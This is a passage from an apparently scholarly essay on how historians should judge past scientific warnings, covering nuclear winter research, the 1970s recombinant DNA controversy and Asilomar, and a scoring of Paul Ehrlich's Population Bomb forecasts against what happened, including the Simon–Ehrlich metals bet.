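The newest evidence comes from the flight log of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes how David Romps and his colleagues used it. Ninety-seven minutes after the explosion, when the plane was about 750 kilometres away and 7.4 kilometres up, the navigator, Theodore Van Kirk, wrote "CLOUD GONE". A military memorandum recorded that haze, not the curvature of the Earth, had limited the crew's view. If so, the top of the cloud was still above the horizon when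 they lost sight of it, which at that distance means the cloud was very tall.

If light travelled in straight lines, the cloud would have had to reach about 15 or 16 kilometres. But air bends light slightly downward, so the cloud could have been lower. Romps's team reconstructed that day's weather, ran 100,000 simulations and concluded with 95 percent confidence that the smoke had reached at least 11.3 kilometres.

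Van Kirk and whoever wrote the memorandum are unusually good witnesses because neither could have had an opinion about nuclear winter. But the argument depends heavily on one remark about haze, and there is little to check it against. Wellerstein (2026), in *The clouds of Hiroshima*, calls the American documentary record of the attack relatively sparse, because the crews were there to carry out the mission, not to document it. The cloud's height also doesn't show how much soot it held, and Hiroshima was largely a city of wood. The height does show that Mills's starting height, about 9 to 13.5 kilometres, was reasonable for a nuclear firestorm. Over India and Pakistan the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 kilometres, so smoke at Mills's starting height would still need the Sun to lift it into the stratosphere.

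### How many would starve

The largest numbers in the public debate come from the last steps in the chain from soot to cooling to famine. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, simulated the effects of 150 million tons of soot in two climate models, and the average global temperature fell by more than 8 °C in both. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine*, then ran crop and fishery models for six amounts of soot between 5 and 150 million tons. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

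The estimate of two billion deaths is for a war with 250 bombs of 100 kilotons each. For the hundred small bombs that Los Alamos and Livermore simulated, the estimate was roughly a quarter of a billion. Xia's team also assumed that countries would stop trading food, which is plausible in such a crisis but is a guess about how governments would behave. More importantly, their simulations began with the soot already in the stratosphere. The study therefore estimates how many people would die if that much soot got there, but it is not evidence that it would.

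Nuclear war could damage the ozone layer as well as cool the climate. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports simulations that Zhihong Zhuo, of the University of Quebec in Montreal, presented in May 2026. In these simulations, a small war in the tropics damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

### The official assessments

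Congress ordered a new review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much cooling any particular war would cause. Its terms excluded radioactive fallout. It offered four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would react, and pointed out that uncertainty grows with each step in the chain of cause and effect. Its main proposal was that several teams run the same inputs through different models, as climate scientists have long done, to learn which results depend on the model.

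Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist on the committee, later told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the work had made her realise how much depends on fuel loads and on how smoke rises. Los Alamos and Robock's group disagree about the same two factors, which she had reviewed with access to the whole literature and some classified work. Scouras and colleagues had also asked for surveys of fuel in likely target cities and for studies of a wider range of wars. They knew of no study of a war between two countries other than the two pairs usually studied.

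Little of this research has begun. In the abstract for an October lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Toon complained that no federal agency had developed a research programme. He wrote that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, and that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from zero to everyone on Earth. Toon has defended the theory of nuclear winter since 1983 and would benefit from such a programme, but the gap he describes matches the committee's findings.

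The United Nations has started a separate assessment. Its Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War has 21 scientists and is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. Unlike the American committee, it will cover radiation. The last UN study of this kind dates from 1988. According to UNA-UK, 144 countries, including China, supported the new study, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

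In May 2026 the Bulletin ran a series on nuclear winter whose introduction raised the moral question of whether scientists who describe wars too small to cause nuclear winter might make such wars more likely. At the launch of their report, the committee's members had instead asked for less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes, as the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported. Martin had found the same disagreement between TTAPS and their critics.

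### Histories with a moving end

How a history of nuclear winter ends depends on when it is written. In 2006 the theory looked like a Cold War episode that had faded away. By 2008, studies of a small war between two regional powers had revived it. In 2018 a Los Alamos study seemed to have refuted the new version, but by 2022 that refutation looked doubtful because the study had simulated fires in dry air. Badash's history of the theory's rise and fall came out in 2009, after the revival had begun.

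Each of these results is also easy to misuse. Reisner's team simulated a hundred small bombs, so their result provides little evidence about the 5,000-megaton war in the original TTAPS paper, and critics of Sagan can't simply use it against him. The 2007 studies didn't vindicate TTAPS either. Toon and Turco worked on both, so the later work confirms the earlier less strongly than independent research would. Livermore's 2020 study is better evidence because its scientists tested two rival claims, neither of which was their own.

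The new work also makes it harder to describe the theory's revision as simply a retreat. In 1986, the term "nuclear autumn" suggested that the predicted effects were shrinking toward something ordinary. If Mills is right, the cold after a small war would be mild compared with the 1983 predictions but would last for more than a decade. A history that follows only the temperature would miss this increase in predicted duration.

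Many findings in the older histories would hold whatever the effects of smoke turn out to be. Historians can establish from documents who said what, who paid for the publicity and how officials in Washington and Moscow used the theory. Martin's letters to the physicists whom Seitz had quoted are as useful as before. His account of the two standards of proof also holds, and there is now a second example of it. The criticism that a one-dimensional model was too crude for the conclusions people drew from it holds as well, because it concerns only the method.

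Other claims depend on how much a nuclear war would cool the planet. Oreskes and Conway's argument requires that most of the doubt was unwarranted. If better models show that rain removes nearly all the soot, Seitz and Teller will have been right to doubt the cooling, although the evidence of their political motives will still stand. Seitz's talk of a meltdown is justified only if there would be little cooling. Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads could be too high or too low. Toon's group finds serious cooling from a hundred small bombs, but a war fought mainly over missile silos and suburbs might use many more and cool the world very little.

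Badash's question about when governments should act on scientific advice falls between these groups. A historian can judge the officials of 1985 by what they had been told, and by that standard they had good reason to pay for more research. The claim that their inaction left the world exposed to a climatic disaster is a separate one, and a historian who makes it needs to give a date and name the model it relies on.

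## Recombinant DNA in participants' memories and in the archives

Only a nuclear war could test the predictions of nuclear winter, but biologists have been splicing DNA for half a century, and hardly anyone still argues that ordinary gene cloning is dangerous. The dispute over recombinant DNA is therefore about how biologists came to agree that the work was safe, and whether the alarm of 1974 was wise or needless.

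### The story the scientists tell

The best-known participant accounts come from Berg, Fredrickson and Maxine Singer, the NIH biochemist who co-chaired the 1973 conference and helped to organise Asilomar. Fredrickson estimated that from 1976 to 1978 recombinant DNA took at least half his time as NIH director, but he did not attend the Asilomar meeting. In his memoir, he says he first saw the place on the meeting's 25th anniversary. He had reconstructed the meeting from records and other people's recollections.

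SV40, a monkey virus, caused tumours in hamsters and had contaminated early polio vaccine given to several million people. Berg wanted to use it to carry genes into animal cells. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island, that she planned to put the virus's genes into *Escherichia coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed because that bacterium lives in the human gut, and he telephoned Berg. After consulting other colleagues, Berg put off that part of the work in the autumn. In a later essay, Berg writes simply that several scientists feared cancer and "we chose to defer our experiments". Distillations reports that Pollack's call made him indignant.

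About 100 scientists, nearly all of them American, discussed the cancer question at a first Asilomar meeting in January 1973. They reviewed the known viruses and found no evidence that any had caused cancer in people. Later that year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made splicing easy, and strangers began phoning Berg to request materials, often for experiments whose dangers they hadn't considered. In April 1974 Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In their July 1974 letter, they asked for the pause, an NIH committee to write rules, and an international meeting.

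Berg drew up the final guest list for that meeting, the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Fredrickson describes three days of technical talks and growing irritation. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted that they had too little experience. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, argued for using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers explained what an injured worker could do in court, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might have the last word on the rules. The scientists became more determined to settle the matter themselves.

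The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg put it to the vote as the lunch bell rang the next day. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. A witness counted about four hands against. Fredrickson names Cohen, Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, and two other scientists later said they had voted no, which makes five. The discrepancy is trivial, but it is typical of the evidence historians have, even for a meeting that was taped.

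The NIH published full guidelines in June 1976. They ranked experiments by risk and required matching precautions, from P1, close to an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a maximum-security one. The riskier experiments also required Brenner's weakened organisms. The NIH first loosened the rules in 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations says the rules became voluntary the following year. But the ethicist LeRoy Walters, a long-serving member of the NIH committee who wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, remembers that some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted a voluntary code, and that Fredrickson and the committee's chairman chose instead to loosen the rules further and keep the committee. Walters is probably right, since Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that NIH guidelines still governed the work.

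### Two lessons from one safe record

In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) accept the now common view that the danger never existed, but they still think caution was worthwhile. In their view, scientists gained enough trust by speaking up to avoid restrictive national laws, and governments accepted rules that could be loosened as knowledge grew.

Watson drew the opposite lesson, although he had signed the 1974 letter. By 1977 he was calling the pause a silly emotional response and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. David Baltimore, another signer, still thought half a century later that things would have been much worse without the pause.

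Berg and Singer claim that the pause had a political benefit, while Watson complains about the lost research, which Walters puts at no more than two or three years. The absence of accidents can't settle this disagreement, because neither side's claim is about accidents. To choose between them, we would need to know how the public and Congress would have reacted if the scientists had kept quiet and a newspaper had found out. Perhaps legislators would have been harsher, or perhaps nobody would have noticed. For Y2K, Quiggin could at least point to Italy as a comparison. There is no such comparison for the pause, because every laboratory observed it.

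Berg's opinion changed too. In February 1978 he drafted a revision of his 1974 letter but never published it. The draft called the earlier fears exaggerated and unwarranted, and argued against a special law on recombinant DNA, a subject on which Congress had 16 bills that year. By 1995 the bills were long gone, and he and Singer could describe the same fears as the start of a prudent policy. He may have believed both, but a historian who had only the 1995 article would not guess that Berg had once wanted to take the warning back.

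The draft's main evidence was that scientists had done more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. This is less than it sounds. Suppose each study carried the same small chance *p* of a noticeable accident. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no accident in *n* studies comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 250 studies, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 1.2 percent, which would be alarming for something that might start an epidemic. For a million, it is three in a million. By 1995 biologists had done millions, so the evidence had become thousands of times stronger. Both figures are too reassuring, though, because the calculation treats all experiments as alike. A million experiments with a harmless gene provide little evidence about the safety of a gene for a toxin. The calculation also counts only harm that somebody would notice.

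### What the participants' accounts leave out

Critics have long complained that nobody at Asilomar discussed the ethics of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer reply that this was deliberate, because there was little time and it was too early to consider applications that were speculative and a long way off.

That is a fair description of changing human genes, but it is much less convincing about commerce. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, looks at two of Berg's graduate students and finds that people were thinking about applications years earlier. In November 1969 Peter Lobban, a student in Berg's department, proposed in his doctoral plan that bacteria with added genes could mass-produce useful substances such as human hormones. In 1973 another student, John Morrow, worked with Cohen and Boyer to clone frog DNA in bacteria, which made Lobban's idea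 look practical. Stanford University filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause and three months before Asilomar. Berg and Morrow already knew of the plan. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976.

Stanford claimed that owning the patent would help it enforce safe practice. Yi is sceptical, because a group at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. These events make it hard to defend the participants' usual account, in which safety was settled first and industry arrived afterwards, though they don't show that anyone at Asilomar voted for financial reasons.

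Yi also reports that Mertz, who often appears in these stories only as the student whose experiment Pollack stopped, had weighed the ethical questions before Pollack raised the medical one. As an undergraduate at MIT she had taken a class with Ethan Signer, the biologist who later argued with Berg on television. Signer taught that people might use gene technology for eugenics or weapons, and that the poor would be most likely to suffer. Mertz said in a 1977 interview that she went ahead with SV40 anyway, partly because it might help cancer research and partly because putting DNA into a bacterium was still a long way from changing people's genes. The interview took place only six years after the events, which is early for a recollection, but during a national row over the subject.

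Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, writes about three scientists who were absent from Asilomar. Francis Crick had no comment when Berg asked him about the SV40 experiment in 1971. The organisers had invited the immunologist Niels Jerne onto their committee. Matthew Meselson was a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, and Cobb thinks his absence mattered because he would have brought an understanding of weapons to a discussion of accidents.

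There were good reasons to want him there. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. On the last day of Asilomar, a member of the Soviet delegation told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then the Soviet government had secretly begun a programme to use the new genetics for weapons.

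Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, add that historians have mostly neglected the European side of the recombinant DNA debate. They find that the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) played a key role in issuing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Histories usually focus on Berg, Singer and Watson partly because of this neglect.

### How the hazard came to be judged small

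In *Molecular Politics*, Wright rejects the idea that governments dropped the controls simply because of new evidence. She interviewed many of the people involved and gathered papers from dozens of collections. In her account, considerable scientific uncertainty remained throughout, and three meetings between 1976 and 1978 did much to produce agreement before biologists had tested most of the hazards.

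| Meeting or experiment | Question | Conclusion | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethesda, August 1976 | Could an altered laboratory bacterium start an epidemic? | Very unlikely | Harm to laboratory workers without any epidemic |
| Falmouth, Massachusetts, June 1977 | Could *E. coli* K12, the usual laboratory strain, become an epidemic pathogen? | No | Transfer of new genes to wild bacteria, and work with other organisms |
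| Ascot, England, January 1978 | Is viral DNA inside K12 more dangerous than the virus itself? | No, and usually less so | Genes that don't come from viruses, and other host bacteria |
| Polyoma experiments, published 1979 | Can mice catch a mouse virus from bacteria that carry its DNA? | Not from the living bacteria | Other viruses, toxins and hormones |

The most striking document is the transcript of the Bethesda meeting, a small gathering at the NIH. One scientist advised the others to concentrate on epidemics, saying that these were what frightened the public and that a strong argument about them would make much of the trouble go away. The scientist called this "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and Wright took her title from the remark.

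Epidemics were also the hazard for which the scientists had the best answer. For an epidemic to occur, the bacterium would have to escape, survive in somebody's gut, make something harmful there and then spread to other people. If any one of these steps was very unlikely, so was an epidemic. K12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, and when volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared within days. Researchers at the Walter Reed Army Institute had even given it genes from the bacterium that causes dysentery, and it still did not cause disease.

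A laboratory worker could fall ill without any of the later steps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) includes a critic's warning about *E. coli* producing insulin in people's guts. Insulin is a poor example because the gut digests it, which is why diabetics inject it. But other proteins might survive digestion or provoke an immune reaction, and the question at Falmouth did not cover them. If K12 dies within days, it can't do much harm of this kind either. Gene transfer was the gap in this argument, because wild gut bacteria that picked up the new gene would not die out.

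Sherwood Gorbach, the physician who chaired the Falmouth meeting, wrote to Fredrickson that those present agreed unanimously that K12 could not become an epidemic pathogen. Some of them objected that there had been no such agreement about transfer to wild strains. Gorbach's letter circulated in Congress and the newspapers long before the scientific papers appeared in 1978. Berg's unpublished draft of February 1978 shows how much broader the claim could become as it was repeated. It  omits the word "epidemic" and reports virtually unanimous agreement among experts that foreign DNA could not turn K12 into an infectious or pathogenic organism.

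Fredrickson has no sympathy with Wright's approach, but one detail in his account supports her case. People complained for years that Asilomar had ignored how unlikely K12 was to turn dangerous. He answers that one of the working groups had made such calculations, and that Anderson and a colleague presented experiments on K12 on the first day, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them. Similar reasoning persuaded the experts at Falmouth two years later, so some of the reassuring evidence of 1977 already existed at the time of Asilomar. The changes between the two meetings included the bills in Congress, a row in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the arrival of specialists in infectious disease, whom the molecular biologists had largely left out.

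The last of these changes can explain a good deal without politics. Anderson's question about raised hands had exposed a gap in knowledge, and inviting people who understood gut infections was the right way to fill it. A scientist who had once worked in medical microbiology complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* that epidemiology and evolution had been badly under-represented in both professional and public discussions.

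The weakened strain that Brenner had called for was another reassurance. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who had at first wanted the 1974 restrictions to go further, bred a form of K12 that died in bile and couldn't build its cell wall without a chemical missing from the gut. It was safe but slow and difficult to grow, and few people needed it once the experts had decided that ordinary K12 was safe enough.

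The polyoma experiments came closest to a direct test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH chose polyoma because it infects mice so easily that even a tiny amount of working virus would be detectable. Mice that received living bacteria with the viral DNA stayed uninfected. Some mice did become infected when injected with a bacterial virus that carried two joined copies of the polyoma DNA, though far less readily than with polyoma itself. Rowe and Martin considered the results reassuring, while critics replied that the scientists had found a new route of infection, if a poor one, and the data fit both descriptions. The NIH first relaxed its rules before the results appeared in print, so the results can't have been the reason.

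Wright also follows the controls in Britain, where trade unionists sat on the committee that supervised the work. British policy differed from American policy for about two years, but after 1978 fear of losing business to other countries outweighed the unions' reservations, and the two converged again. Walters also notes that industrial countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time, but he uses this to support the view that the NIH had acted reasonably. Scientists everywhere read the same papers and governments worried about the same competitors, so we can't tell from the timing whether Wright or Walters is right. A country with good microbiologists but no biotechnology industry would be a better test, but neither of them offers one.

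### The dispute in Cambridge

Wright's history deals mostly with committees. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist at Tufts University, paid more attention to the public quarrel, in which he had taken part. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge held hearings on a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build, stopped the research for three months and appointed a board of residents to study it. The board included a nun, an engineer, a former mayor and Krimsky himself.

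Opposition had begun among scientists. Science for the People, a left-wing group that grew out of the movement against the Vietnam War, had sent an open letter to Asilomar demanding public participation. Jonathan Beckwith, who had led the first team to isolate a gene, signed the letter, but the meeting never formally discussed it. In 1976 the group's MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, students and others about their working conditions. Respondents complained of poor training and having no clean place to eat. A debate over killer epidemics could easily miss these practical problems, and the people raising them were the most likely to get hurt. The group's magazine also argued against leaving the matter to specialists. One such article, *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), weighed the promise of the new research against its "grim hazards".

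In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) explains why the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up the cause. Vellucci had fought Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He also believed his father had died of a disease he caught from working in the city. At the hearings, Vellucci asked about drains and recalled waking as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. In this way he made genetic research a matter of public health, over which a city has legal power. The residents' board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the work under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

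Krimsky thought national policy soon overtook such local debates. Scheffler disagrees, because the NIH rules applied only to federally funded researchers and most of the work soon became commercial. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules. In 1982, while the young company Biogen was negotiating for a factory in Cambridge, a technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president took samples from the sewers. Biogen still preferred a city with rules. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) mentions that Cambridge once accidentally left its safety rules out of the published bylaws, and that Biogen reminded officials to put them back.

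Scheffler's explanation is that banks would not lend money for a building if an angry council might close it. With local rules in place, lenders knew what a company had to do. This explains well why firms accepted the rules and even asked for them, and the evidence comes from business and government records rather than from participants' memories of their own good judgment. It explains less well why the industry grew in Boston. Firms also wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and the industry also flourished around San Francisco, where Genentech began and some companies looked for places with fewer rules.

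Cambridge may also have received too much attention. Much of what historians know about the debate there comes from a collection of interviews, press cuttings and a film of the hearings, which the historian Charles Weiner started at MIT in 1975. Weiner wanted to record history as it happened and to refute the myth that science is neutral. In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, Leber (2025) argues that the collection helped to create a new myth, that Cambridge was the dramatic peak of the debate and a model of public participation. He thinks that Krimsky and Wright spread this myth, and that events in Cambridge were less revolutionary than they suggest.

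Leber's argument makes it harder to use the archive simply to correct memory, because someone chose the people to interview and wrote the questions. Mertz's account of her student years comes from this collection. Those choices don't make her account false, and it is still much closer to the events than anything Berg and Singer wrote in 1995. But Krimsky, Wright and Cobb all drew on the same tapes, so their histories are not independent evidence.

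### Asilomar as a model

Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, calls Asilomar a byword for a scientific community reaching consensus on a difficult subject. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, examined how people use that memory in his 2015 essay *Remembering the Future*. In the usual version, scientists create something new, notice its dangers before anybody else and contain them, while law and the public lag behind. Hurlbut objects that this gives scientists the right to decide what counts as a danger. If other people raise a worry or start a debate before scientists do, it looks ignorant or premature.

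Gene editing fits his argument well. *Trust in Science* points out that some of the scientists who had led the call for the pause in the 1970s were also involved in the debate about editing human embryos, and that they referred to Asilomar as the "original discussions". According to *Governing with public engagement*, Berg, Baltimore and others trace the precedents for today's policies to 1975, partly in order to tell a story about scientists taking responsibility. A history that began in 1969, when Beckwith and his colleague James Shapiro warned the public about their own isolated gene, would be a story about scientists asking for outside control. (People who argue about AI now use the Asilomar precedent as well.)

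Critics can also read too much into the participants' words. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as saying that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", and takes this as the reason for the pause. Berg and Singer describe much the same fear in 1995, but they say that some scientists felt it in response to criticism during the 1970s. They add that informing the public had helped. Scientists may well have felt the fear in 1974 too, but a letter from that year would be much better evidence than a sentence written decades later.

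### Was the consensus wrong?

The scientist at Bethesda who wanted to talk about epidemics for public relations reasons may still have been right about them. But a legislator in 1978 would have wanted to know that, as Wright's evidence shows, the experts had agreed on less than they and their allies told Congress and had chosen the question partly because they could answer it.

The first of scientists' two replies is about what happens in nature. In the 1970s many people feared that moving genes between species would break an ancient barrier. Biologists have since found that genes also move between species without human help, and Berg and Singer say that this worry has largely disappeared. Altered bacteria also tend to lose out to wild ones, because carrying an extra gene uses energy and usually brings no advantage.

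They also reply by pointing to the safety record, which is stronger evidence here than for Y2K because the NIH removed most of its precautions while the experiments continued and multiplied. By 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching them. If the early rules had been preventing a common danger, it should have appeared once they were gone, and it hasn't. The experts of 1977 were right about ordinary cloning in K12, and on this point the later evidence matters far more than how they reached their agreement.

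It is harder to say the same about everything the 1974 letter covered. Some of the experiments it named, such as giving bacteria resistance to drugs that doctors rely on, still need special approval in the United States, so their safety record comes from work done under restrictions. The experts at Falmouth had also spoken only about one tame bacterium. In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia reported that they had added a mouse gene to mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile, and had instead made a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. This was the general kind of accident that Berg's committee had feared, in an organism that nobody at Falmouth had considered. The long record without a known accident is also no evidence about the risk of deliberate harm, which the organisers of Asilomar kept off the agenda.

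## The population bomb scored against what happened

Unlike the biologists of 1974, who gave no date for the accident they feared, Ehrlich dated his famines, so a reader can check his book against what happened. This takes some care, because he mixed predictions with projections and invented stories, and was much surer of himself in the prologue than in the chapters.

### What he committed himself to

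In the prologue Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". About thirty pages later he was more careful, saying that the exact scale of the famines was difficult to guess. He wrote that the optimists expected the misery of 1968 to last for perhaps two more decades, while the pessimists expected massive famines "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and that people should plan accordingly. Scoring this passage instead of the prologue is kinder to Ehrlich, but he still backed the wrong side. The share of people who went hungry fell, which was a better outcome than even his optimists expected.

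The prologue's forecast was much less accurate. "Hundreds of millions" of deaths means at least 200 million, but famine killed four to five million people in the 1970s, so the forecast was at least 40 times the actual toll.

A defender could reply that famine deaths are the wrong thing to count. Ehrlich explains that starving people often die of disease first, and that nobody keeps good records of these deaths. He cites an estimate of 3.5 million starvation deaths in 1968 and another of five million deaths a year from malnutrition among Indian children alone. By this broader count, hunger killed tens of millions of people in the 1970s, and with a loose enough definition the total might approach the number he predicted.

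His forecast about the death rate closes this loophole, because a death counts whatever the doctor writes on the certificate. Two hundred million deaths in a decade is 20 million a year, or 16.5 million more than the 3.5 million he thought were already occurring. The world had about four billion people in the middle of the decade, so the extra deaths would have been

16.5 million ÷ 4 billion ≈ 4 per 1,000 people a year

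The United Nations estimates that the world's death rate was about 12 or 13 per 1,000 people in the late 1960s. The forecast in *The Population Bomb* implied a rise to 16 or 17, but by 1980 the rate had fallen to 10 or 11.

Some of the smaller claims in the book did better.

| Claim in 1968 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| India will not be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever" | Large imports continued into the mid-1970s, then nearly stopped | Right about 1971, wrong about "ever" |
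| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | It had nearly that many more, and the grain harvest had grown in proportion | Wrong |
| The United States will need 600 billion gallons of water a day in 1984 | It used about 400 billion in 1985 | Wrong |
| The world's population is doubling about every 37 years | It took about 43 years to double | Fairly close |

The claim about 200 million Indians comes from Raymond Ewell, who had long experience of India and whom Ehrlich quotes with approval. India's grain harvest rose from about 95 million tonnes in 1967–68 to about 130 million in 1980–81, but the population grew at about the same rate, so grain per person hardly changed. Indians were no worse fed than before, though many had already been badly fed.

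Ehrlich also quotes Louis Bean, who gave two-to-one odds that the harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. It passed 108 million in 1970–71. Bean was wrong too, but he had allowed a one-in-three chance of that, so a single miss is weak evidence about his skill. Ehrlich gave no odds for the famines he predicted, so he made no such allowance for being wrong.

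Ehrlich's predictions about population were his most successful, though his arithmetic was sometimes wrong. He says that Costa Rica's population was doubling every 17 years, with 41 births and just under 9 deaths per 1,000 people. Those rates give about 22 years, so he seems to have forgotten to subtract the deaths. His population predictions also succeeded partly because his famine predictions were wrong, since the population would have grown more slowly if hundreds of millions of people had starved.

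### Three stories about the future

Ehrlich called the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* possibilities and wrote that none of them would come true as stated. Critics often quote them as predictions, but it is unfair to count them against him as failed ones. In the first scenario, China explodes five nuclear devices off the West Coast in the 1970s, and the fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, smog kills 90,000 people in Los Angeles, and cockroaches are the most intelligent survivors of a nuclear war in 1980.

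But he finished that sentence by writing that the scenarios "describe the kinds of disasters that will occur", which *is* a prediction. In the third scenario, which he presents as the cheerful one, the United States stops sending food to India, Egypt and other countries it considers beyond hope, and perhaps half a billion people starve before the "die-back" ends around 1985. Ehrlich challenges his readers to write a more optimistic scenario. His disclaimer therefore covers the details of each scenario but not the mass starvation in all three, and what happened was better than any of them.

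Ehrlich's projections need the same care. He mentions that Calcutta could have 66 million inhabitants by 2000 if current trends continued, but adds that they cannot continue, so the figure should not be scored as a forecast.

### Did new crops save the forecast?

Ehrlich can't claim that better farming averted the famines, given how he worded his prediction. He allowed that growing more food could save many lives, but called this a stay of execution unless it came with population control.

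Ehrlich knew about the new high-yield grains from research centres in Mexico and Asia. He calls them the most promising way to reduce the coming famines, writes that they could at least double yields under proper conditions, and reports that farmers had planted some 16 million acres of them in the 1967–68 crop year. Among other reasons for caution, he cites a plant pathologist's warning that India was planting Mexican wheat after very little testing and that unknown diseases might attack it. He concludes that it would be wise to accept the gloomier estimates until the new grains had proved successful. This was a reasonable way to plan for bad luck, but it is hard to reconcile with the certainty of the prologue.

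It is also hard to credit the book with the rescue, because the seeds had already been planted when it came out in May 1968.

Falling birth rates don't explain why the forecast failed either, because most of the people who needed food in the 1970s were already alive in 1968. Ehrlich thought family planning had failed, and he compared people who welcomed a drop in the birth rate to someone who sees spring coming because 22 December is two degrees warmer than the day before. But world population growth was close to its peak of about 2 percent a year when he wrote this, and it has slowed since.

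The danger may still have been real. In 1966 the United States shipped nine million tons of wheat to India, a quarter of the American crop. India might have had a terrible famine in the following decade if it had kept the old seeds and received less food aid. A historian could test this counterfactual with harvest records and a model of what the old varieties would have yielded. It may well be true, but it is a different claim from Ehrlich's.

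### The Ehrlichs' answer in 2009

Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended the book in a 2009 essay, *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They judged that it had achieved its purpose of making people take population seriously. They called the scenarios their biggest tactical error and admitted that they were far off, above all in timing, because they had underestimated the world's resilience. They still thought famine, plague and the climatic effects of nuclear war had been the right things to worry about. They considered the book's most serious flaw to be that it was too optimistic, because in 1968 they had not known how much damage greenhouse gases would do.

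The point about population holds, since the world had gone from 3.5 billion people to almost seven billion. So does the admission about the scenarios. Ehrlich also deserves some credit on climate. In 1968 he described the greenhouse effect and warned that a few degrees of warming could melt the polar ice, though he added that nobody could yet predict the overall result of polluting the air. The planet was warming by 2009, but that doesn't make up for his failed prediction of famine in the 1970s.

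### Five metals

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought that resources were becoming more plentiful. In 1980 he invited anyone who disagreed to choose a raw material and a date more than a year away, and offered to bet that its price would fall by then. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the bet ran for ten years from 29 September 1980.

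On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. Simon took the bigger risk, because a price can rise without limit but can't fall below zero.

In October 1990 Simon found a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07 in his post. If the sum is in 1980 dollars, the calculation is short:

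1,000 − 576.07 = 423.93

Metals that had cost $1,000 now cost about $424 in 1980 dollars, a fall of 57.6 percent. If Ehrlich and Simon settled in 1990 dollars instead, the fall was smaller. American consumer prices had risen by nearly 60 percent, so the original $1,000 would have become about $1,590 and the metals would have cost about $1,014, which is 36 percent less. The larger fall is more likely. Public Radio Tulsa gives an average fall of 50 percent, and *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reports that all five metals had become cheaper even before adjusting for inflation.

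The result of the bet doesn't show whether *The Population Bomb* was right, because the book was mostly about food and Ehrlich bet on metals. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, Simon's offer also covered crops, so Ehrlich could have bet on wheat instead.

### The same bet in other decades

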